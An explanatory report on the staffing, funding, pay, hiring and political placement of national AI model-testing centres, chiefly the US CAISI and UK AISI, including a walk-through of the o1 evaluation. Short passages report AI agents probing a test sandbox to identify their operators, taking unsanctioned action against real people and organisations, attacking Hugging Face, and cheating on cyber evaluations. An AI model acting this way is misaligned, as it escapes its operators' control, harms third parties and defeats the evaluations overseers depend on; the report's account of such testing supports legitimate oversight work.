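# Staffing, funding and political placement of national AI model-testing centres

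## What the testing centres are and what an evaluation requires

A national AI model-testing centre is a government body whose own technical staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous capabilities. They try to establish whether a model could break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Where they can, they test the model before its developer releases it, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. Britain and the United States announced the first two centres in November 2023, and governments in Asia, Europe, Canada and Australia have since set up their own.

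Most of these centres have no power over the models they test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the new institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and will hold no responsibility for release decisions. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with road safety. The US highway safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI testing centre only tests models and writes up the results, and it usually has to ask the developer for access.

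Developers run similar tests themselves and know their models better than any outsider does. The UK government argued that the work should be repeated because nobody outside a company could verify the company's results, and companies followed no common standard of quality. It also argued that only governments can test for some threats to national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A private auditor may be just as skilled as a government centre but does not see intelligence on what a particular group of attackers knows and lacks. A centre has no product to sell, but its independence is limited if it has no legal powers, because it then depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

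### The US centre

The US centre has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST (2023) presented as part of its response to a new executive order from President Biden. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and has no regulatory role. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, 2025), and NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay inside NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation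 of Super Intelligence Force*, and NIST adopted the term. Its general page on AI, last edited on 30 September, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

The latest change appears to be in wording. In June 2025 NIST described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI".

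That page lists six duties for the centre. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and looks for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter. It helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and it develops tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Finally, it represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty that can conflict with evaluating the same industry's products.

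### Counterparts in other countries

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had one AI researcher when the institute's chair arrived in June 2023, and the team had more than 30 by May 2024 (AI Security Institute, 2024). The institute's *About* page reported over 100 technical staff in autumn 2026. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government press release on the change that the institute's work would stay the same, while a ministerial statement to UK Parliament stressed risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its programme remains broader than the American one and includes research on how AI systems influence people's views and whether humans can keep control of a system that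 does not behave as intended.

In the European Union, by contrast, the institution that evaluates a model can also fine the company behind it, because the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The other centres are less well documented. Japan's AI Safety Institute studies models and writes guidance, including a guide to AI incidents based on the premise that they are inevitable. Canada's institute has been a partner of UK AISI since May 2024, and Australia's signed an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026 to share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*. France works with the UK through Inria, its national research institute for digital science. Singapore placed its centre in a university, South Korea chose a public electronics research institute, and India built a network of academic partners.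 Centres can compare methods through an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 is a good case to follow because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their working methods in unusual detail. The model is long out of date, but the test required research engineers, cyber experts, biologists and measurement specialists, all of whom NIST was still seeking a year later in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains the reasoning behind many of the steps.

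An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement between the centre and the developer, because neither the American nor the British centre can compel a developer to hand over a model. In May 2026 Microsoft announced one with each centre in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research and tests before and after release, and that they build on earlier partnerships that the parties renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. This stage requires lawyers and people whom a company's leadership will take seriously, but no computing power.

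Then the developer gives the evaluators access to the model. UK AISI asks for the version that the public will get and for one with its safeguards off, because refusals and filters would hide what the model can do. It also asks for regular conversations with the company's engineers and the results of the company's own tests. Security staff are involved too, because an unreleased model is a trade secret. UK AISI restricts information to named groups and gives each company and each exercise a code name. With o1, the two centres received an early version that lacked some of its final safeguards and made frequent errors when it tried to use software tools. A centre can test an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without the developer's permission, but it needs the hardware to run it. NIST reported that CAISI tested one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

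By this point the evaluators should already have chosen their tests. UK AISI's staff start with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and cyber specialists or biologists then devise tasks that match the steps. The institute approves the experiments and a draft of the report before it receives the model, so that nobody designs a test in a rush or adjusts it to fit the result. The centres tested o1 on biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. For the cyber tests, the US centre used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. A developer cannot have trained its model on private tasks, but they take a lot of work to make, and UK AISI said that building its test suites in the first year took thousands of hours.

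Research engineers build the test environment. A language model only produces text, so they write software that turns it into an agent. The software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, runs the model's reply as a command on a sealed-off virtual machine, and feeds the output back, repeatedly. For the cyber tasks, o1 had a command line, a Python interpreter and a program for taking apart compiled code. Isolating the virtual machine matters far more now than it did in 2024. In April 2026, an agent in a UK AISI sandbox worked out which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests that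 summer, which led the institute to change its protocols. A centre with too few security engineers could therefore cause harm itself.

Testing a model involves repeated runs. The o1 teams first tried a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults that were limiting the model's performance. They corrected their prompts and software, ran all the tasks, found more faults, corrected those and ran everything again. On Cybench, each model had ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt, for a total of as many as 40,000 messages per model on one benchmark in one domain. The American team also ran older models for comparison.

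The results show why a centre needs someone who understands statistics. The Americans counted a task as solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. On that measure o1 solved 45% of the tasks and the best older model 35%, which is 18 tasks against 14. The report measures uncertainty by the standard error, which is the standard deviation across tasks divided by √(N − 1), where N is the number of tasks. For a 45% success rate on 40 tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a lead of four tasks is only weak evidence that o1 was better. A paired comparison could be more precise, because all models faced the same tasks. In the British tests, o1 solved 79% of the tasks rated as within reach of a technical non-expert, while the best older model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%. Two competent teams working on the same model at the same time disagreed on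 whether it was ahead of its predecessors, most likely because they chose different tasks.

A centre that can afford only short runs will also tend to underestimate what models can do. The centres spent much less on each o1 task than a human expert would have cost, and they acknowledged that their figures might understate the model's ability for that reason. In 2026, UK AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes how capable it appears and how fast the field seems to be moving.

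Some grading is automatic, such as checking whether the model submitted the right flag in a cyber task. Open-ended questions in biology are harder to mark, so UK AISI has experts write a marking scheme, has another language model apply it, and checks that model's marks against human ones. People then have to read transcripts of the runs. For o1, cyber specialists from the US centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, read them to judge how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak. This reading has since become more important, because a score alone does not reveal cheating, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

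The length of an evaluation depends on how worrying the first results are. Under UK AISI's 2024 scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggest a jump in a dangerous capability, staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as looking for new ways around the safeguards. If they find something serious, outside experts in the subject probe the model for several weeks. Researchers may also run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools like a search engine. Done in sequence, these stages take more than a month. UK AISI called the scheme its ideal and admitted that evaluators often work against an imminent release date set by the developer.

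The developer receives the findings first. The two centres gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1 came out on 5 December 2024, and UK AISI announced the joint evaluation publicly on 18 December. Evaluations also serve officials. UK AISI was set up to inform ministers and regulators, and in the American case two security agencies had already read the transcripts. The published report includes a warning not to take its results as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release.

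### Money, people, leadership and access

An evaluation can fail at any of these stages, and a centre cannot easily make up for one missing input with more of another. Money pays for salaries, secure machines and longer runs. The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press. But money cannot secure access to an unreleased model if the developer declines to share it, and access is of little use without staff who can test the model properly. If the o1 teams had lacked engineers able to tell a formatting fault from a real inability, they would have underestimated the model's abilities and their report would have been falsely reassuring.

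An evaluation also requires leadership, which is easier to overlook because lists of methods don't include it. Leaders have to persuade a company to sign an agreement, approve the evaluation's design before the model arrives, and decide whether an odd result from the quick tests justifies weeks of expert time while the company waits to launch. They also have to agree with the intelligence agencies on how much to tell a developer about a finding that involves national security. UK AISI was still working out its approach to this in 2024. As of November 2026, the US centre has no permanent director, and the head of NIST does the job alongside his own.

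## Budgets: what the centres receive and what it buys

The US centre gets its money through NIST. Congress funds NIST's research, and a statement accompanying the spending law limits how much of that money NIST may use for the centre. The limit for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was $10 million. The centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

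### How the money reaches the US centre

NIST starts work on a budget more than a year before it can spend the money. It sends a request to the Commerce Department, which sends its own to the White House budget office. At both stages, officials align the figures with the administration's priorities, according to a March 2026 *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal of NIST. The centre's request therefore goes through two rounds of political review before Congress sees it.

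Congress treats the President's budget as a proposal. The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill to fund the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, the two chambers agree on a common text, and the President signs it. The executive branch then reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

This took a long time in fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that the two chambers agreed on a bill only in January, while a temporary law kept the government open until 30 January. The President signed the bill on 23 January, according to fedbudgetguy's online tracker of spending bills, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Gates and Szakal still listed the spending plan as under review on 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

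A temporary law of this kind, known as a continuing resolution, usually lets agencies spend at the previous year's rate but not start anything new. A centre that expects an increase can't yet use it to hire. If the resolution expires before Congress passes another funding law, the government shuts down, and most civilian staff who depend on annual funding have to stop work. A testing centre may then miss an evaluation altogether, because a developer that plans to release a model in three weeks has no duty to wait.

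### Why some sources say $55 million

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for work through the centre, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members also describe the $10 million as part of the $55 million. Some accounts attribute the whole sum to the centre. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), for example, says the centre had just received $55 million, its largest allocation ever.

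NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but it could give the centre less than $10 million without going against the statement. The $10 million limit dates from the centre's first full budget. According to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), NIST could use up to $10 million a year for what was then the AI Safety Institute, and Congress had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in fiscal 2024 and kept it at that level in 2025. The centre's allowance has therefore stayed flat for three years, while the models and tests have become much more demanding.

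The centre has found some money elsewhere. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 newsletter article, put its funding for the year at about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), the fund's managers have prioritised full repayment since May 2025, though they may still accept partial repayment for urgent projects. If the centre has to repay everything, the loan only brings forward money from later budgets.

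### Fiscal 2027

The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The base is slightly above the $10 million limit, so NIST apparently counts some other money. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would add 34 posts and expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four.

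In June, Gates and Szakal gave a target of $28 million in a second *NIST Budget Update*. The two figures probably refer to the same request. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17 million, including almost $1 million to adjust for inflation, and Gates and Szakal seem to have counted the whole rise as money for the centre.

No other NIST programme would get more than an adjustment for inflation. The administration wants to cut the agency's budget from $1.847 billion to $854 million, although $663 million of that reduction comes from dropping one-off projects that members of Congress added to the 2026 budget. Quantum research would lose about a third of its funding and biotechnology 35%. The request is therefore a strong sign of support for the centre, but the centre would still rely on a shrinking agency for its personnel office, purchasing and buildings.

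Congress has yet to decide. The House bill includes $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than even the President requested and, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million less than in 2026. Any increase for the centre within that total would have to come from other laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of that bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate figure for the centre.

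The government is running on another continuing resolution. It expires on 11 December, and by mid-November the Senate committee had not announced a meeting to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Military construction funding stays largely at the 2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service, cited in an earlier article, The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same holds for NIST, the centre can count on about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, and the 34 new posts have to wait.

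### H.R. 9363 and the $100 million estimate

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so the centre would not receive this money unless the appropriations committees provided it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

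The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, considers $20 million too little for the centre's many responsibilities. Roll Call (2026) reported that he proposed $100 million a year at the committee's session, then withdrew the amendment. The House Science Committee record shows that he also withdrew an amendment that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its work. At the same session, the committee gave the centre the new task of assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own, but added no money to the bill.

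There are two explanations for the withdrawal. Obernolte said that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, blamed a procedural rule that bars such bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Transformer was wrong that lawmakers never formally introduced the larger sum, since the committee's record lists the amendment. But a ceiling would explain why members who wanted more money settled for less. The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said in his opening statement that he fully supported a higher figure. He also warned, according to Roll Call, against authorising the centre in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

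The centre's funding came up again at a House hearing on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but did not name a sum. He explained that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they earn more in the private sector, and that bringing them in for fixed-term government jobs costs money. Obernolte said the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. Any increase would come as overall federal research funding shrinks, since Kratsios told the same hearing that it would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

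Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had put the same $100 million figure in a draft of a broader AI law, under which the centre would also license and oversee private auditors of AI models. The figure is a guess at the cost of a centre with more duties than the present one, so it is a poor measure of how underfunded the centre is today.

### The gap with Britain

The Associated Press reported that the American budget is one-eighth of the British one. With an American appropriation of $10 million, that would give UK AISI around $80 million a year. In July, Transformer had written that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American one. The two ratios are compatible if Transformer included the loan, because almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. If it counted only the appropriation, the British budget would be under $60 million and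 the Associated Press would have overstated the gap.

The first reading seems more likely, because Transformer gives the $15 million in the same article. On that reading, one-eighth is roughly right for the money Congress appropriates, but the ratio is about one-sixth for what the US centre could spend in 2026. Both ratios depend on the exchange rate. UK AISI also has the broader research programme, so the gap in spending on tests alone is probably smaller.

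The gap in staff is smaller too. Transformer put the British workforce at more than three times the American one but gave no headcounts. If Britain has almost six times the money and more than three times the people, it has up to twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on higher pay, computing or outside research. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so if Transformer's ratio also holds for them, the US centre has around 30.

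NIST's budget documents list 93 posts for AI in fiscal 2026, but like the $55 million, these cover all of NIST's AI work, not just model testing.

Comparisons with other countries are harder to interpret because the institutions do different jobs. The EU's AI Office, for example, also needs staff to enforce the AI Act.

### How many people the money pays for

A simple formula turns a budget into a number of staff:

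staff affordable = budget × (1 − share for computing and contracts) ÷ full cost per person

If we assume that a centre spends 30% of its budget on computing and contracts, and that each employee costs $280,000 a year including benefits, equipment and office costs, then a budget of $10 million leaves $7 million for staff, which pays for 25 people. A budget of $100 million pays for 250.

NIST's 2027 budget request provides a check on these assumptions. Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16.05 million increase, or 32%. The rest includes $3 million for research and development contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment. The share for pay and benefits is this low partly because NIST expects new staff to start during the year, so the 34 posts amount to 25 full-time workers in 2027. If all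 the posts were filled for the whole year, pay and benefits would come to about $6.8 million, or 42% of the increase.

The formula's 30% for computing and contracts is therefore too low by NIST's standards, since NIST would spend almost 60% on things other than pay and benefits even in a full year. But the formula allows $280,000 per person, well above the roughly $200,000 that NIST budgets for pay and benefits, though part of that difference is equipment and office costs that NIST lists separately. The two differences partly cancel out. NIST's plan funds one post per $472,000, or 21 people for $10 million. The table applies both methods to the sums under discussion.

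| Annual sum | What it is | Date and status | Staff at 30% and $280,000 | Staff at NIST's planned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | US appropriation | Fiscal 2026, enacted | 25 | 21 |
| About $15 million | US appropriation plus half of the loan | July 2026, Transformer's estimate | 37 | 31 |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | June 2026, approved in committee | 50 | 42 |
| $27 million | President's request for the US centre | Fiscal 2027, awaiting Congress | 67 | 57 |
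| About $80 million | UK AISI's budget, from the Associated Press's ratio | November 2026, estimate | 200 | 169 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the US centre's need | July 2026, no bill passed | 250 | 211 |

The staff numbers show how many people each sum could pay for, not how many work at a centre. Still, the results for $10 million and $15 million are close to the 30 or so technical staff implied by Transformer's ratio. A team of that size has to cover cyber, biology, chemistry, software engineering, security, foreign models and agreements with developers, so it may have only a few people for each, and a whole field of testing can stop if two of them leave.

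A centre with a fixed budget must also choose between spending on computing and spending on staff. Longer test runs increase computing costs, leaving less money to employ people who design the tests and read the transcripts. If the $10 million centre raised its spending on computing and contracts from 30% to 50% of its budget, it could employ 17 people instead of 25.

### Reasons for restraint

The White House and lawmakers of both parties have publicly argued for more money, and ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked for it too. There are still reasons to be careful about a tenfold increase.

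NIST's budget figures for fiscal 2025 suggest that money was not the only constraint on its AI work. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI that year, and NIST committed only $38.2 million of it by the end of the year. The remaining $12.8 million is more than the entire allowance of NIST's AI testing centre. NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes each committed more than 97% of their funding in the same year. The AI figures cover all of NIST's AI work and do not show how much of the uncommitted money belonged to the centre. The year was also unusual, because the Commerce Secretary gave the centre a new name and mission in June.

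Specialists from several other agencies also do some of this work, taking part in the centre's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A bigger centre might hire its own biologists and cyber experts when the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies already employ some. But in the o1 evaluation, the security agencies contributed people who could judge the transcripts, while the centre's engineers had to set up and run the tests. Borrowed experts can't replace a permanent team that sets up and runs tests for every model, and their agencies can call them back.

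Developers often help by giving the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and they also run many similar tests at their own expense. But a centre that relied on those tests to save money would no longer be an independent check on the companies.

The return on the extra money is also uncertain. NIST's plan would produce four more published reports in 2027 for $16 million. The cost per report is less than the $4 million this implies, because the money also pays for evaluations that officials use and the public never sees. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It stopped publishing its assessments in June, so the number of published reports has become a poor measure of its output.

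These objections are stronger against the $100 million than against the administration's request. NIST has listed the posts and purchases that make up the $27 million, while the $100 million is a rough estimate for duties that Congress has not yet assigned. H.R. 9363 would authorise $7 million a year less than the administration requested for 2027, and if it passes unchanged, opponents of the full increase could cite it. Even with the full amount, NIST would have to hire 34 people for the new posts, most of whom could earn more elsewhere, as Kratsios told the House.

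## Pay and hiring rules: why evaluators are hard to recruit

NIST hopes to hire its 34 people from a small pool of candidates. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, lists hands-on research with large language models, papers at leading machine-learning conferences and clean experimental code. Recruits would look for ways around the safeguards of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want people with the same background to build.

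The American centre, CAISI, needs similar engineers. A vacancy notice for its Frontier Assessment team, which tests American and foreign models, lists machine-learning experiments, evaluation software and briefings for officials among the duties. In 2026, CAISI also looked for someone to prepare biological AI models, including tools for designing molecules, for testing and then test them. Few people know enough about both biology and machine learning to do that job.

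### What the centres pay

In December 2025 the US centre, CAISI, offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. A repost of CAISI's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* in early 2026 listed $121,785 to $197,200, about 1% more.

NIST uses a few broad pay bands instead of the government's usual 15 grades, and both jobs cover bands ZP-IV and ZP-V. Applicants need a year of specialised experience equivalent to grade 12 of the ordinary scale for the lower band, or grade 14 for the higher one. NIST links pay to performance, so a good evaluator's salary can rise, but only to the government-wide ceiling on ordinary civil-service salaries, which is the top of the advertised range. Because of this ceiling, a manager can earn no more than a senior researcher. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) had the same maximum of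 $195,200.

UK AISI pays above the civil-service scale by adding a technical allowance to each recruit's ordinary base salary, bringing it up to a total that the institute sets by level. The table shows the amounts in the September 2026 advert. The dollar figures use a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, implied by a May 2026 New York Times report that The Indian Express carried as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

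| UK AISI level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$128,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$155,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | $168,000–$182,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $195,000 |

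The two centres pay almost the same at the top. Lower down, the American centre probably pays more, since its minimum salary is well above the British level 3 and falls in the middle of level 4. British staff also get an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on base salary. At level 7 this is about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be on the full £145,000.

The British totals may not have risen for some time. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an undated and apparently older advert for UK AISI, lists the same total for level 3 but a base salary of £35,720. If it is older, the institute has since raised the base by £4,130 and cut the allowance by the same amount, which slightly improves the recruit's pension but leaves total pay unchanged.

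The allowance still gives UK AISI a clear pay advantage over British public research. In June 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in a government-backed programme on AI security. The lowest salary at UK AISI is more than £13,000 above the top of that range. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised another defence and security post that summer, on a fixed-term contract, at almost the same pay.

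Developers are much harder to compete with. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express. These packages combine salary and shares, and their value depends on what the shares are worth when the employee can sell them.

### What a two-year tour of duty costs the candidate

The fixed-term jobs that Kratsios has in mind for the US centre are "tours of duty", after which people go back to industry or academia. A simple formula gives the approximate cost to someone who accepts:

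cost of the tour = years served × (pay in the other job − pay at the centre)

Suppose a developer offers an American engineer $1 million a year in salary and shares, which is low compared with the packages that UK AISI's staff gave up. Over two years at the American centre's top salary of $197,200, the engineer would earn $394,400 instead of $2 million, and so give up about $1.6 million before tax. The loss in London would be nearly the same, at about $1.55 million with the pension contribution included.

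Government pay is a serious obstacle to recruiting people who already have an offer from a frontier developer, but much less of one for academics and engineers from other industries. An engineer who earns $250,000 at an ordinary software company would lose about $106,000 over two years at the US centre. A researcher on £51,465 at the Alan Turing Institute who joined UK AISI at the bottom of level 4 would gain about £67,000 over the same period.

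To match the $1 million offer, the US centre would have to spend a tenth of its annual appropriation on one person. Paying ten people an extra $50,000 a year each would cost $500,000, or 5% of the appropriation. That raise would make no real difference to the engineer with the $1 million offer, but it would nearly close the gap for the one on $250,000. Congress could therefore improve the pool of candidates fairly cheaply by raising the pay ceiling, but the centre would still have to attract the most sought-after people by other means.

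The formula leaves out what happens after the tour. A former evaluator may be worth more to an employer, or may have missed two years of a fast-moving field and a large rise in a company's share price. It also holds only if the job lasts two years, which an American recruit can't take for granted.

### How NIST hires

Applicants to the US centre apply through the government's jobs website with a résumé of up to two pages, and NIST doesn't read anything beyond that. The personnel office then checks for a year of specialised experience and for four competencies in IT-related work: attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. Education doesn't count towards the requirements for the Frontier Assessment post. A researcher with a doctorate and many papers could therefore fail at this stage by describing the papers but not the software behind them.

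NIST has direct-hire authority, a legal exemption for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". The office can therefore send everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring official, without rating and ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans as it would in an ordinary federal competition. Federal employees who have lost their jobs can still claim priority if they score at least 85 in a separate assessment. The authority gives the centre a wider choice of candidates and less paperwork, but it does not change the pay ceiling or guarantee a quick appointment. NIST accepted applications for the supervisor's job for one week in January 2025, and for the research scientist's job for almost four weeks that December.

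UK AISI devotes more of its hiring process to technical questions. According to its *Careers* page, candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. The red-team job advert lists up to six stages, ending with a conversation with the institute's senior leaders, and an applicant with an offer from a developer may not wait to complete them all.

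British civil-service rules also cause problems with both recruiting and keeping staff. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, told the website GovInsider that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to identify specialists. In a small research field, an applicant's name is often the best guide to their work. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he also described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire faster while keeping the usual interviews and oversight. He blamed rigid promotion rules for frustration among people already in government.

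### Term appointments and borrowed staff

The Frontier Assessment job is a fixed-term appointment that NIST can extend to four years without a new competition. A fixed term suits someone who wants to return to industry, and the centre can change its mix of skills as models change. The price is constant recruitment. A centre that wants to keep its size must replace, on average, this many people a year:

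replacements per year = number of staff ÷ average stay in years

The US centre is estimated to have roughly 30 technical staff. It would have to replace seven or eight of them a year if they stayed four years on average, and 15 if they stayed only two. UK AISI's Tech Nation advert asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months. With 100 technical staff, it would need 50 new people a year if everyone left at that point. New staff have to learn the test software and the security rules, so short stays leave less time for evaluations.

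The US centre can also use people without putting them on its payroll. In December 2025 NIST invited experts to apply as guest researchers or to work with the centre through non-profit organisations. The Applied Systems team takes fellows through the National Academies' research associateship programme, which has application rounds in February and August. These routes bring in academics and new methods, but a programme with two rounds a year is little help when the centre needs a cyber specialist before a model comes out next month.

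Federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The home institution can keep the person as an employee and may continue to pay the salary, so an academic can join a centre without giving up a permanent post. However, the university may want its researcher back. The Act also does not cover company employees, so a frontier developer could not lend an engineer this way.

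NIST also has a programme for students and recent graduates at partner universities. One of its part-time AI posts, in a different part of NIST from the centre, pays $20 to $24 an hour, according to *NIST PREP Research Associate in Computer Science and AI*, a listing by SURA, an association of universities. The programme could give the centre assistants but not the experienced engineers it lacks.

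Centres can also use contractors. A company can supply engineers outside the federal salary bands, and a centre can drop them when the work ends. But a contract costs more per person if the company pays market salaries and adds its own profit, and knowledge of how a test works may leave with the contractor. UK AISI takes people on secondment and on consulting contracts as well as employing them directly. A secondment solves the pay problem if the home employer makes up the difference, but an evaluator still paid by a developer has a conflict of interest.

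### Citizenship and security clearance

Every employee of the US centre must be a US citizen, which excludes foreign researchers who work at AI companies in the United States. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas. Its other posts require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or something similar. Xander Davies, an American who co-leads its misuse red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

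Security vetting limits Britain's openness to foreign experts because it depends on how long someone has lived in the country. Every successful candidate for the red team must pass basic checks, and the institute strongly prefers people who can also get a counter-terrorism clearance. That clearance and the next one up usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. A foreign expert can therefore start work on a model's safeguards but may wait years to see classified information about the people who might exploit them. Wallich considers this a real loss because these experts can't share what they know in classified meetings.

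The nationality restriction matters most in chemistry and biology, where some of the gravest risks lie. A 2025 advert for a UK AISI researcher in those fields required Developed Vetting, a security clearance it described as largely restricted to UK nationals, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. For jobs like this, Britain recruits from a much smaller population than the United States does.

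The United States also has a good reason to require citizenship, since the centre works with the intelligence agencies and citizens are much easier to give security clearance. But plenty of evaluation work needs no classified material. NIST could reserve the citizenship rule for sensitive jobs, as UK AISI does with its highest clearance, if federal law and the Commerce Department allowed it.

### Job security since 2025

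President Trump began his second term with a hiring freeze in January 2025, the same month NIST advertised the supervisor's job. His administration then offered federal employees a deferred resignation programme. Staff who agreed to leave by 30 September 2025 were put on administrative leave with full pay until they left, according to *Agency Workforce Changes*, from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. This is a risky way to save money for a government that wants skilled staff, because those with other job offers can most easily accept.

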